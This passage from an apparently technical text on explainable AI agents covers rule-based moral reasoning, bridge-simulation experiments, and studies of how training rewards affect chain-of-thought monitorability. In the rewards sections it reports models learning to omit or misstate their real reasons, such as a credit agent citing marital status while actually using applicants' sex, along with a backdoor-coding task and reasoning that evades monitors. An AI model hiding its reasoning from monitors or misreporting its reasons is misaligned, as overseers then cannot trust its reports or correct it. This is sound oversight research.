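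GRACE's rules also contain variables. "If *X* is private information, protect *X*" covers a patient's address, diagnosis and location without a separate rule for each. The moral module fills in the variables from the current conversation before it applies the priorities. But it does not rank two uses of the same rule against each other. If a patient asks the assistant to keep her sister informed and later asks it to tell her family nothing, the rule about following wishes applies twice with opposite results, and the theory does not resolve the conflict.

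### The therapy assistant, case by case

Jahn and colleagues show the modules at work on their imaginary therapy assistant. It starts with two rules:

- δ₁: if information is private, protect it.
- δ₂: if the patient expresses a wish, follow it.

Suppose an AI assistant has two rules. The first is to keep diagnoses private, and the second, which has priority, is to follow patients' wishes. If a patient asks the assistant to send his diagnosis to his doctor, the rules conflict, and the assistant may send it because patients' wishes outrank privacy. Anyone can read this justification directly from the rules and their priorities.

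In the next case, a patient with depression writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The message reveals where he will be, which is private, and contains no request. Only δ₁ applies, so the moral module's only instruction is to protect his location. The decision-making module cannot alert anyone effectively without disclosing the location, so it does nothing. The Guard confirms that this discloses no information and allows it.

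The justification is again easy to read, and here it exposes a serious gap in the theory. The assistant stayed silent because the location was private, and it had no rule about harm.

GRACE relies on an outside authority, the moral advisor, to fill such gaps. The advisor's feedback names the action that was wrong, the kind of action that should have replaced it, and the reason. Here, the assistant did nothing when it should have reported the risk, because harm was foreseeable. The moral module still has its record of what it permitted, so it can tell where the fault lay. Reporting was not on the list, which means that the theory was wrong and the other two modules had done what it required. It adds a rule and ranks it above δ₁:

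- δ₃: if harm is foreseeable, report the risk.

The patient then sends a second message that repeats the plan and adds "please do not intervene". All three rules now apply. Reporting the risk means disclosing the location, so δ₃ defeats δ₁. Reporting also goes against the patient's wish, but nobody has ranked δ₂ and δ₃. The moral module therefore permits two kinds of action, reporting the risk and following the wish, and passes both to the decision-making module.

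That module might use its therapeutic goal, an estimate of how likely the patient is to harm himself, or a prediction of whether an intervention would succeed. In the paper's example, it proposes a phone call to report the risk, because reporting fits the goal of providing good therapy. The Guard then checks whether the call counts as reporting, and might reject it if the number did not belong to an emergency service.

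An auditor can reconstruct part of this decision: privacy was overridden because harm was foreseeable, both remaining options were permitted, and the call complied with one of them. But the theory does not explain why the assistant made the call instead of leaving the patient alone, because it permitted both on the same facts. In the hardest of these cases, the decision-making module therefore makes the most important choice, even though the design was meant to constrain that module. If the module is a language model, the explanation has to come from the model, and it is then an ordinary stated rationale that someone has to test.

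The designers could rank δ₃ above δ₂, and then the theory would explain the call. They might have good grounds for leaving the order open, since a therapist would respect some refusals and override others. In that case, they should at least make the moral module record that it found no answer, or send such conflicts to a person. Otherwise a reader may see a list of rules beside the decision and assume the rules settled it.

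The open conflict also affects privacy, though less obviously. Under Horty's definition, a triggered rule of higher priority defeats a lower one even if the agent does not act on the higher rule. So δ₃ defeats the privacy rule whether or not the assistant reports anything. If the assistant follows the patient's wish, it only has to refrain from intervening. It could tell his employer where he is, and the Guard would have no ground for objecting as long as the disclosure did not count as an intervention. A specification writer would need a narrower rule, under which foreseeable harm permits disclosure only to people who can help.

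The Guard's test passes an action that fits at least one permitted kind, which works when the permitted kinds are alternatives, as in the second message. But if two compatible duties both apply, such as protecting an address and avoiding a painful subject, an action that meets only one of them also passes. The writer can prevent this by joining the two duties into a single kind of action.

### Reason-based agents on a bridge

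The therapy assistant is hypothetical, so the evidence about how such agents behave comes from a much simpler world. Baum and colleagues describe a grid where an agent has to carry a package across a narrow bridge between two shores. People wander around and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out. If the agent walks into someone on the bridge, it pushes that person in. The agent has one rule to wait if there is a person on the bridge and another to rescue anyone who is drowning.

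For each duty, the program looks up which next moves could begin to fulfil it, and it allows only moves that fit all the binding duties. Researchers call this kind of filter a shield. Suppose the agent stands beside someone on the bridge while another person is drowning on the far side. Only a step forward begins the rescue, but the duty to wait rules that out. No move fits both duties, so the program records them as incompatible and consults the priorities. If there are no priorities, the agent picks one of the proper scenarios at random. Random choice is a poor way to decide whom to save, but the agent can report it truthfully, which is harder when a neural network breaks the tie.

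Baum and colleagues present this as a design and leave its evaluation to later work. They also assume that someone has already listed, for every situation, the moves that could begin to fulfil each duty.

Dargasz (2025) built and tested a version in her master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. Her agent treats the duty not to push people as a constraint, which a shield enforces while the agent makes its delivery. The duty to rescue is a separate goal, so when it is binding, a separately trained rescue network takes control. She trained the delivery and rescue networks for 3,000 episodes each and a third network to predict which moves would push someone. An automated judge with a hand-written reason theory then corrected the agent for 100 episodes. The agent started with no rules and learned a rule for each duty, along with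 the judge's ranking of rescue above not pushing.

Dargasz compared it with an agent trained on one reward that combined delivery, rescues and pushes. She set the weight on the moral part with a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which finds the smallest weight that guarantees morally optimal behaviour. Each agent then ran for 1,000 episodes:

| Result over 1,000 episodes | Reason-based agent | Agent with combined reward |
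|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Episodes with a successful rescue | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The reason-based agent pushed someone in each of the 44 episodes where it detected a conflict between its duties, and never otherwise. The reason theory therefore explains every push exactly, but none of the pushes was necessary, because in this simulation the agent can let the person on the bridge move on and still reach the drowning person in time. The agent with the combined reward learned to do this by waiting one step.

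The rescue counts are harder to compare. Both agents carried out a rescue whenever someone was in the water, but the agent with the combined reward had more people to rescue because it had learned where a passer-by would fall in and went there to wait. The reason-based agent acted only once someone needed rescuing, and by then it had often finished its delivery.

The pushes depend on how Dargasz defined the duty to rescue, not just on the use of rules. The duty was to make the rescue network's next move immediately, so a pause of one step violates it. If the duty were to reach the person before they drown, a pause would be compatible with both rules and the agent would find no conflict. But applying this second definition requires knowing how long a person can stay afloat, which Dargasz assumes the judge does not know. The other agent learned the timing from experience in a simulation where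 it never varied.

The weight needed in the combined reward also depends on where the agent starts. When the agent always started from the same place, a weight of 0.53 on the moral part was enough. When it could start anywhere, the minimum rose to 3.56, because the agent might be one step from completing its delivery when it had to turn back. Like the penalty of 21 for a privacy breach, the right weight depends on situations that can't be inferred from the number alone.

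Dargasz then made the reason-based agent's world less predictable and started every episode in the dilemma. Each collision now had a 50% chance of pushing the person into the water. With a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the agent pushed someone into the water in 456 of 1,000 episodes and completed the rescue in 761. With a 30% chance of drowning, it pushed someone into the water in 450 episodes and completed the rescue in 413.

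Dargasz argues that the ranking remained sound, because the judge didn't know these probabilities. That is a fair defence of the judge, but with a fixed priority the agent behaves the same way whether rushing to the rescue usually works or usually fails. She suggests that visible signs of distress could count as morally relevant facts, and a writer could add them to the premises of the rules. It is less clear how likely drowning has to be before the ranking should change. She did not test the combined reward under these conditions, because the method for setting its weight works only when each action has a single possible result.

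### When the rule and the behaviour come apart

The judge and the agent could agree on every rule and still disagree about what the rules required. The judge took "do not push anyone" to mean that the agent should stay off the bridge while someone was on it. The agent's network had learned only to avoid collisions, so the agent walked onto the bridge and stopped short of the other person. The judge also expected the agent to rescue whoever had fallen in first, but the agent rescued whoever was nearest. In both cases, the judge kept sending corrections to an agent whose reasoning already matched its own.

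So a correct derivation does not guarantee that the agent will behave as a reader of the rule expects. "I am bound not to push anyone" was true of this agent, but someone relying on it might have expected the agent to keep much further away from people. The specification has to define each duty in terms of behaviour, and a tester has to check the trained network against that definition.

Adding a penalty for pushing people to the rescue network's training might prevent some of the 44 pushes, but it would make this problem worse. Dargasz lists running policies with several objectives inside a hierarchy of reasons as a direction for future work. A rescue network with the added penalty could learn to pause for a step on the bridge, which is better behaviour. The explanation drawn from the reason theory would still be that rescue was the binding duty and had defeated the duty not to push. That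 explanation would omit why the agent paused, which was to avoid a push. To keep the explanation accurate, the designer would have to write the trade-off into the theory or state that the network makes trade-offs of its own.

The two parts also affect each other during training. Dargasz trained one delivery network without the shield, in a world where a person permanently blocked the shorter of two bridges. Once she switched the shield on, the agent kept trying to enter the blocked bridge and completed none of its 1,000 deliveries. A network trained with the shield took the other bridge and completed all of them. A developer who adds a rule to a finished agent may therefore have to retrain it. Keeping the parts separate limits the retraining, because a change in where people fall into the water affects the rescue network but need not affect the reason theory.

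None of these results measures GRACE as a whole. The agent in the bridge simulation receives as input whether someone is on the bridge or in the water, so the experiments did not test whether an agent can recognise morally relevant facts for itself, as the therapy assistant would have to. Besides the loss of task performance, Jahn and colleagues still have to measure the extra computation, how reliably the agent follows its norms in new situations, how well it learns from real human overseers, and how good its justifications are. They also still need to choose a formal language for kinds of action and generate the Guard's checks automatically from it.

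### Who writes the rules, and how corrections go wrong

GRACE gives the moral advisor the final say but leaves open who the advisor is. Jahn and colleagues mention users, overseers, expert committees and rules that come out of a public process. The choice matters because if the patient in the therapy example were the advisor, he could object to the phone call and teach the assistant that his wishes outrank any risk to his life.

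The argument for case-by-case correction is that nobody can foresee every situation a therapy assistant will meet, and that people are used to criticising an action by giving a reason. But the assistant acquired its rule about harm only after it had left a suicidal patient without help. Developers would have to make such corrections in simulation before patients used the assistant, and the simulation would cover only the situations somebody had thought to include.

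An assistant can also learn more from a correction than the advisor intended, because GRACE ranks the new rule above every rule that applied in the criticised case. Suppose the patient's first message had ended with a request not to talk about his family. The rule about wishes would then have applied too, and the correction would have ranked δ₃ above it, although the request had nothing to do with the mistake. When the second message arrived, the assistant would have had to report the risk. The same correction would thus have settled the conflict that the original theory left open, probably without the advisor noticing. In the feedback, the advisor gives the right action and the reason for it, but cannot specify which rule should have been overridden.

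Contradictory corrections do more damage. Suppose that one judge teaches the bridge agent to put rescue first, and another later criticises it for pushing someone. If the agent follows Baum and colleagues' update procedure as written, each rule now ranks above the other. Each defeats the other whenever they conflict, so neither is binding, and the agent goes on with its delivery while the person drowns. Later corrections cannot repair this, because the procedure ranks the corrected rule above the rules that the agent acted on, and here the agent acted on none.

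Baum and colleagues acknowledge that people may give inconsistent feedback, and they leave the problem to future research. They planned to avoid it at first by using an automated judge with a consistent theory, as Dargasz then did. A deployed system would need to reject any correction that creates a circle in the priorities and ask the advisors to settle their disagreement. Explicit rules make these circles easy to find, because a program can check the priorities every time they change, whereas two people who give a neural network contradictory feedback may never find out.

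### Reasons in ordinary language

Companies that build language models mostly write their specifications in prose. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models both give reasons for many of their instructions. These reasons help people criticise the instructions, and a model that has learned from the text may apply an instruction's purpose to a case that no rule mentions, which GRACE could do only after someone added a rule. But the text contains no procedure for deriving an action from the facts of a case. Jahn and colleagues make a related complaint about Constitutional AI, which uses written principles to train a model. They object that the reasoning still takes place inside a neural network, with no transparent way to justify the result. If such a model refuses a request and quotes the printed reason, an auditor can confirm that the reason is in the document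 and bears on the case. She cannot reproduce an inference from the reason to the refusal, as she could with the lender's two rules, so she has to find out by experiment whether the reason influenced the model.

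## Choosing what a stated rationale is rewarded for

When developers decide what training will reward, they can score a model's written reasoning as well as the result it reaches. Scoring the reasoning changes what the model writes, and some rewards also make the reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model does.

### Five ways to treat a rationale

Suppose again that the credit agent includes the field for marital status and sex because information about sex raises accuracy, and explains that marital status indicates a stable household. A lender that trains the agent can leave this explanation unscored. Otherwise it needs a grader, which is a program (often another language model) that assigns the score. The mark then depends on what the grader checks:

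| What the lender rewards | What the grader checks | Mark for this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Whether the text is clear and in the required format | High |
| Agreement with a rule | Whether the text respects the rule against using applicants' sex | High if the grader reads only the text, low if it also looks up the field |
| Correctness | Whether the data support the claim and the conclusion follows | Depends on the data |
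| Faithfulness | Whether the agent chose the field for this reason | Low |

Only faithfulness concerns how the agent came to its choice, and it is the hardest to score because graders can't judge it from the explanation alone. They have to change the facts that the explanation cites and check whether the agent then chooses differently. They would have to do this for thousands of explanations during training.

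Lee and colleagues' score for the credit agent's claims is a substitute that needs fewer resources, but it rewards correct claims, because their retraining test checks the finished credit model and not how the agent chose its inputs.

### What each part of the reward acts on

Kaufmann, Lindner, Zimmermann and Shah (2026) studied what happens when a developer scores a model's chain of thought. They split the total reward into two terms:

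*R* = *R*ₒᵤₜ(*y*) + *R*꜀ₒₜ(*c*)

Here *y* is the model's final output and *c* is its chain of thought. The reasoning term *R*꜀ₒₜ depends only on the words in the chain of thought, so it puts pressure on the wording. The output term *R*ₒᵤₜ depends only on the final output, so it puts pressure on the computation that produces it. The formula does not require the words and the computation to match. Kaufmann and colleagues assume that they mostly match before training, because language models learn to reason in human language and tend to write down the critical steps of a hard problem.

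The output term also shapes the chain of thought indirectly, even when the developer leaves the reasoning unscored. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes training as, in effect, a search for the chains of thought most useful for reaching a high-reward answer.

The credit agent submits claims about its design along with each proposal, so those claims are part of its output. A lender could score them without scoring the chain of thought that came before them. The term λ · *s* in Lee and colleagues' reward would then belong to *R*ₒᵤₜ. This term differs from a score for wording because the same claim can pass or fail depending on the credit model it describes.

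The usual names for rewards do not settle what a grader has read. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, distinguish rewards by when they arrive. An outcome-level reward gives one number at the end of the response, and training maximises its expected value E[*R*(*x*, *y*)] for a prompt *x*. A step-level reward gives a number *R*ₖ at the end of each of *K* reasoning steps, and training maximises the expected sum

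E[*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₖ]

In their notation, however, *y* is the complete response, including any reasoning, so a grader could read all of the reasoning and still give an "outcome-level" reward. If a specification is meant to reward only outcomes, it should state which parts of the response the grader receives.

### Aligned, orthogonal and in-conflict rewards

Before training, Kaufmann and colleagues classify each pair of terms by asking whether a chain of thought could both score well and accurately describe the computation that the output term requires.

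Suppose one reward term scores a model's output and another scores its written reasoning. The terms are in conflict if no reasoning text can score well and also truthfully show how the model earns its output reward. The model can then keep its reasoning truthful and lose reward, or earn the full reward with reasoning that leaves out what matters. The terms are orthogonal if some text can both score well and be truthful. For example, a rule that the model must reason in capital letters is orthogonal to almost any task, since capital letters can express any thought. The terms are aligned if writing high-scoring text makes the model carry out computations that improve its output, as when a grader rewards sound steps in a proof.

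The classification predicts how training will affect monitorability, which is how well a second program, the monitor, can infer properties of a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning. Monitorability differs from faithfulness because a monitor may reach the right verdict from reasoning that only partly describes the model's computation. Kaufmann and colleagues do not assume that a chain of thought is always faithful.

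They tested the predictions on two tasks. In one, the model tracks a series of coin flips and reports the final state, and the monitor looks for reasoning about the coin. In the other, the model writes code containing a backdoor (a hidden way to bypass the program's security), and the monitor looks for reasoning about the backdoor. They trained models on different pairs of rewards, using ordinary reinforcement learning and a version that works through the prompt. Monitorability collapsed under the in-conflict pairs and stayed high under the orthogonal and aligned ones.

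In-conflict rewards were also much harder for the models to maximise. This may explain why monitorability did not fall in some earlier experiments that penalised certain kinds of reasoning. The pressure from the penalties may have been too weak to overcome the model's tendency to write down its working.

The experiments support avoiding conflict more strongly than they support seeking alignment. In theory, aligned rewards should improve monitorability, but the reported result is only that monitorability did not fall. The classification is also harder to apply to lending than to coin flips. It requires a developer to know what computation the output term calls for, and developers often train a network because nobody knows how to do the task.

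### Three rewards for the credit agent

Suppose the lender trains the credit agent's language model and also scores its reasoning. (Lee and colleagues kept the language model fixed, so their agent was not trained on such a score.) The score might reward the agent for reasoning about one input at a time, under a heading for each. This is orthogonal to a reward for accuracy, because the agent can put its real reasoning about each input under that input's heading.

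Next, suppose the lender deducts points whenever the reasoning mentions applicants' sex. If information about sex raises accuracy and the output term rewards only accuracy, the agent scores highest by using that information and citing other factors in its reasoning. The deduction therefore discourages the agent from reporting discrimination, although the lender meant it to discourage the discrimination itself.

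The lender can remove this conflict by applying the rule to the system's design. If software removes every field that records sex before the agent starts, the agent can't benefit from using that information and omitting it from its reasoning. The conflict returns if the agent can raise accuracy by combining other fields that together reveal an applicant's sex.

Finally, the lender might reward the agent for correctly deriving the cut-off at which the bank should refuse an applicant. Under Hofmann's cost table, that cut-off is a one-in-six chance of a bad loan. If the output term is the expected cost of the bank's decisions, this reward is aligned, because the correct cut-off is the one with the lowest expected cost.

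But if another team at the bank has set the output term to accuracy, the same reward conflicts with that term. To earn both, the agent has to derive a cut-off of one sixth but build a model that uses one half.

| Reward for the reasoning | Reward for the design | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| A heading for each input | Accuracy | Orthogonal |
| No mention of applicants' sex | Accuracy | In conflict if sex helps prediction |
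| No mention of applicants' sex | Accuracy, with no information about sex available | Orthogonal |
| Correct cut-off from the cost table | Low expected cost | Aligned |
| Correct cut-off from the cost table | Accuracy | In conflict |

So a lender cannot approve a reward for reasoning once and reuse it. Anyone who changes the output term has to classify the pair again.

### What training incentives do to monitorability

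Developers rarely try to make reasoning misleading, but some incentives they use might have that effect. One is a length penalty, which rewards shorter reasoning to make the model cheaper to run. Another is KL regularisation, which penalises the model for drifting too far from its behaviour before training.

In 2025, MacDermott, Wei and colleagues tested both incentives on a reasoning model. They measured monitorability by whether a monitor could predict a key hidden variable from the model's reasoning. After controlling for the model's accuracy, they found no consistent effect from either. They also found that the monitor did worse when they penalised the model for the monitor's correct predictions, but did not reliably do better when they rewarded the model for being easy to monitor.

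Kaufmann and colleagues' classification would predict the damage from penalising the monitor's accuracy. If the hidden variable determines the answer, text that describes the computation will reveal the variable, and the penalty falls on that text. The classification may also explain the mixed results for length penalties. Reasoning about an easy problem can be both short and complete, but on a long coin-flip problem, text short enough to score well may have no room for the working. Kaufmann and colleagues found that a length penalty of this in-conflict kind reduced monitorability.

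More surprisingly, rewarding monitorability did not reliably help. This may be because the reward encourages the model to report the variable without making the report useful for the task. In that case the reward is orthogonal, and the classification predicts no change. MacDermott and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume that rewarding readable reasoning will produce it.

Monitorability can also rise when nobody rewards it. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores a model only on answers that a program can check, such as the result of a sum. Researchers had noticed that monitorability often improved early in this kind of training. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, investigated when this happens. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on mathematics, code, science and following instructions with explicit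 constraints. They rewarded only the accuracy and format of the answers.

To measure monitorability, they mostly inserted hints into questions and asked a monitor to judge from the reasoning whether the hint had influenced the answer. The score, called g-mean², is

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

TPR is the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches, and TNR is the share of uninfluenced answers that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches 100% and clears none, so it scores zero. The table shows the average gains for the two models on tests of science, code and general knowledge:

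| Training data | Largest gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction-following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Instruction-following only | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code only | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics only | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science only | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures are somewhat inflated because they are the best result at any point in the first 300 steps, but the differences between rows are still large. The averages also hide some losses. When Xiong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on science alone, its monitorability fell slightly on science. It fell significantly on code and on a test of whether a monitor can tell that a model is underperforming on purpose.

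Instruction-following data helped even when it came late. Xiong and colleagues trained each model for 600 steps on the other three kinds of data, then for 600 steps on instruction-following data. Qwen3-4B peaked at 0.639, against 0.542 for the version that never saw instruction-following data. The smaller model reached 0.566, against 0.420. These models trained for 1,200 steps and the comparison models for 800, so some of the difference could come from the extra training.

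Monitorability did not reliably improve with performance, and for some combinations of model and subject the two moved in opposite directions. Xiong and colleagues attribute the gains in monitorability mainly to less varied responses and closer attention to the prompt. They did not find that the models' answers had come to depend more on their reasoning. A monitor can become more accurate without any such change, so a rising g-mean² does not prove that a model's rationales are faithful.

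OpenAI found similar results at a much larger scale. In two of its frontier training runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI cautions that these are only two runs and that much longer training could still harm monitorability.

These studies used different models and measures, so their scores are not directly comparable. They agree that monitoring gets worse when the reward penalises reasoning for revealing something that the task reward encourages the model to use, and that a reward which ignores the reasoning can leave it easier or harder to monitor, depending on the task and the data. None found a way of scoring reasoning that reliably makes it easier to monitor.

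### Graders that read the reasoning

A lender may still have to choose among these criteria even if a capable language model reads the agent's full reasoning and judges its overall quality. Pan and colleagues list "faithfulness bias" among the known failures of reward models, alongside a bias towards length and errors in deciding which steps deserve credit. They attribute all three to training that maximises a proxy for good reasoning, since the proxy can diverge from good reasoning itself.

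Two versions of an agent might produce the same design but explain it differently. One writes that it included the personal-status field because information about sex raised accuracy by 0.02. The other writes that it included the field because marital status indicates a stable household. Since the designs are equally accurate, the grader's mark for the explanation decides which version earns more reward. Most graders would probably prefer the second explanation, because in the first the agent admits to breaking a rule. If the first is true, training then pushes the agent away from the explanation that the lender most needed to read. Agarwal and colleagues described the same incentive in training on human feedback.

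This incentive remains even with a better grader if the grader still sees only text. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human ratings applies here too, since a rater who does not know how the model reached its decision can judge only plausibility. The lender can do better by penalising the design. If the deduction for using the field is the same whatever the agent writes about it, an honest explanation does not reduce the agent's reward any further.

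Another safeguard is to give the grader evidence that does not come from the agent. In the credit case, that would be the list of fields and the results of retraining the model without each one. The grader could then mark down a false claim about the design, although the evidence would still not show why the agent chose the field.

### Separate scores for process and outcome

Developers can score both how an agent worked and what it achieved without adding the scores together. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader for agents that operate websites, for instance to book a table or buy a product. The grader produces a process score between 0 and 1 and a separate yes-or-no verdict on the outcome. The process score measures how well the agent carried out the task, not the reasons it gave.

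For each task, the grader draws up a list of criteria, each worth a number of points. The process score is

*r* = points earned ÷ points available

counting only criteria that apply. Suppose a shopper asks for a blue jacket in medium, with gift wrapping if the shop offers it. Finding the jacket is worth 3 points, choosing the size 2, putting it in the basket 4 and adding the wrapping 1. The shop has no gift wrapping, so 9 points are available. The agent finds the right jacket and size, but the shop demands a login that the agent doesn't have. The grader does not penalise obstacles outside the agent's control, so the process score is 9 ÷ 9 = 1, and the outcome is a failure. Had the agent picked the wrong size before it reached the login page, it would have scored 7 ÷ 9, or about 0.78, with the same outcome.

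Rosset and colleagues argue that merging the two questions makes the reward either too lenient, crediting an agent for effort when the shopper has no jacket, or too harsh, blaming the agent for the login page. The argument resembles Jahn and colleagues' case against flattened objectives, because in both a single number doesn't show which part failed.

Rosset and colleagues' grader agreed with human judges about as often as the judges agreed with each other. It wrongly reported success in 1–8% of cases, while two earlier graders did so at least 22% and 45% of the time. These gains came from the whole design, so they do not show how much separating the scores contributed. The researchers attribute about half of the improvement in agreement to better lists of criteria.

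Some of their methods would also work in a grader for stated rationales. Their grader writes its criteria from the task alone, before it sees what the agent did, because they found that when a language model wrote and applied criteria in one step, it tailored the criteria to the agent's behaviour. A grader of the credit agent's claims could likewise list what a good rationale must address before reading one. Their grader also gives screenshots priority over the agent's own account, and it avoids penalizing the same mistake repeatedly, which matters for rationales because one false premise can invalidate every step after it.

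A lender that followed this example would report the credit model's accuracy and the claims' score separately. Training may still need a single total, but the lender could see whether a rise in it came from better credit models or from better-scoring claims.

### Leaving reasoning unscored

The leading AI companies have mostly chosen not to score the chain of thought. OpenAI argues that training should teach the model to treat its reasoning as a private space where it can think without punishment. If training doesn't penalize the model for writing down a bad idea, the model has no incentive to leave it out.

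The companies have not always kept to this policy. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI discovered that some graders could read recent models' chains of thought during training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of training episodes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function for Mythos, and that the same error went unnoticed throughout the training of two other models.

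OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably had no substantial effect. Seeing the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the grader's scores, and the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI also retrained *GPT-5.4 Instant* and got the same monitorability score, but it did not retrain *GPT-5.4 Thinking*.

Redwood Research's reviewer mostly agreed, and judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare but important statements. Suppose a model mentions a harmful goal in one of every thousand affected episodes, and the grader penalizes it only in those episodes. That amounts to 15 episodes in every million (the review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error). The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal, and an average monitorability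 score would hardly change. The reviewer put the chance of such an effect at perhaps 3%. But training runs are so large that even a tiny share of episodes may involve more training than most published experiments.

The review also warns against focusing too much on keeping graders away from the reasoning. Rewards for outputs can spill over into the chain of thought, so a model that learns to give agreeable answers may start to reason agreeably. Companies also train new models on text from older ones, which may pass on any reluctance to state certain things. Either effect could be larger than that of a small amount of accidental grading. The lender also risks spillover if it rewards the claims in the credit agent's output, even if it leaves the agent's chain of thought unscored.

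OpenAI still recommends the policy. Its September 2026 guidelines for reinforcement learning include keeping a model's step-by-step reasoning hidden from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

Earlier that month, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had disclosed that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests in which nobody asks the model to evade a monitor. In these tests, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning did worse with Astra than with Sol at most reasoning lengths, though the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to Astra's shorter and less informative chains of thought. In two of the test settings, a gap remained even when the chains of thought were equally long.

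Other results in the same tests favour Astra. A monitor that saw only actions and final answers did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes some of this improvement to quirks of the tests, but in two settings Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions. So a model can behave better and give more candid answers while its chain of thought becomes less useful to a monitor.

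The evidence does not show that hiding the reasoning from graders failed in Astra's case. The guidelines appeared after Astra's release and describe what developers should do, so they do not establish what Astra's graders saw. OpenAI had also made many other changes, including to the composition of the pre-training data and the grading of outputs. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) adds that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly. The safety experts it cites worried mainly that other companies would take the technique further, and did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Shorter reasoning accounts for much of the measured gap, but that leaves open why the new model reasons more briefly.

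Xiong and colleagues' experiments are better evidence on whether leaving reasoning unscored is enough. Their rewards did not depend on the content of the reasoning, and one of their models still became harder to monitor when they trained it only on science. Leaving the reasoning unscored removes one incentive to omit things from it, but other features of training can still make it less informative, so developers have to keep measuring monitorability. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

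If monitorability does fall, a developer can change the reward or switch to a smaller model that reasons for longer. OpenAI found in 2025 that such a model could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. It calls the extra computation a "monitorability tax". It trained each model only once, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

Outsiders may soon learn more about what OpenAI's training rewards. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the company signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine training data and intermediate versions of models to see whether training gave the models any incentive to work against their developers, and whether their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Apollo plans to publish a report on training incentives, though OpenAI may ask it to remove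 confidential information.

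## Checking explicit reasons by formal methods

Developers monitor a language model's written reasoning because they can't read its reasons directly. Some agents store their reasons as entries in a program, and a computer can check those entries before anyone uses the agent. Trained networks have no such entries, so researchers have proposed a definition of intention based on how an agent's choices would change in different circumstances.

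### Beliefs, goals and intentions

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent keeps three kinds of entry in memory. Its beliefs are the information it has about itself and its surroundings, and they may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing.

The agent also has plans that connect these entries to actions. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, use a BDI programming language called GWENDOLEN, in which every plan has the form

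trigger : guard ← body

The trigger is an event, usually a new belief or a new goal. The guard is a condition on the agent's beliefs and goals that must hold before the agent can use the plan. The body is a list of steps, which may change the agent's beliefs and goals or act on the world.

Suppose a developer writes the therapy assistant in this style, with two plans:

- When you start to believe there is a risk of harm, adopt the goal of disclosing the patient's location to his emergency contact.
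- When you adopt that goal, and you believe the patient has an emergency contact, look up the contact's number and then send the location.

If the assistant sends a location, an auditor can trace the action back to the second plan, the goal that triggered it, the first plan and finally the belief about harm. This trace identifies the assistant's motivating reason without relying on anything the assistant writes about itself. It resembles a derivation from GRACE's reason theory, but it also shows what the assistant was trying to achieve.

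### Searching every run

A trace explains one action after the fact, but before deployment a reviewer wants to know what the assistant could do in any situation. In model checking, a program follows every possible run of a system and looks for one that breaks a stated rule.

Most model checkers search a simplified model of the system, which may differ from the software that people will use. Dennis and colleagues use Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), which searches the agent's actual program. It can return to any point where the run might have gone differently and try the alternative. This is much slower than searching a model.

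The reviewer writes the rule in temporal logic, where □ means "at every moment from now on" and ◇ means "at some moment". AJPF adds operators for the agent's own entries. **B** *f* is true when *f* follows from the agent's beliefs, and **I** *f* is true when *f* is one of its goals and it has selected a plan to achieve it. **A** *f* is true when *f* was the agent's last action. The rule "the assistant never intends to disclose a patient's location unless it believes there is a risk of harm" becomes

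□(**I** disclose → **B** risk)

The two plans above break this rule in the following run:

| Step | Event | Believes there is a risk | Intends to disclose | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The patient writes that he will hurt himself | Yes | No | Kept |
| 2 | The assistant adopts the goal and selects the second plan | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| 3 | During the number look-up, the patient writes that he is safe with his sister | No | Yes | Broken |
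| 4 | The assistant sends the location | No | Yes | Broken |

Someone testing the assistant by hand could easily miss this, because it happens only if the second message arrives during the look-up. The developer can add a third plan that drops the goal when the assistant stops believing in the risk. The assistant will then keep the location to itself, but the rule still fails for the instant between losing the belief and dropping the goal. If that instant is harmless, the reviewer can check the action instead of the intention. Dennis and colleagues proved a rule of this kind for a car's cruise control, under which the car accelerates only when it believes it is a safe distance from the car in front:

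□(**A** accelerate → **B** safe)

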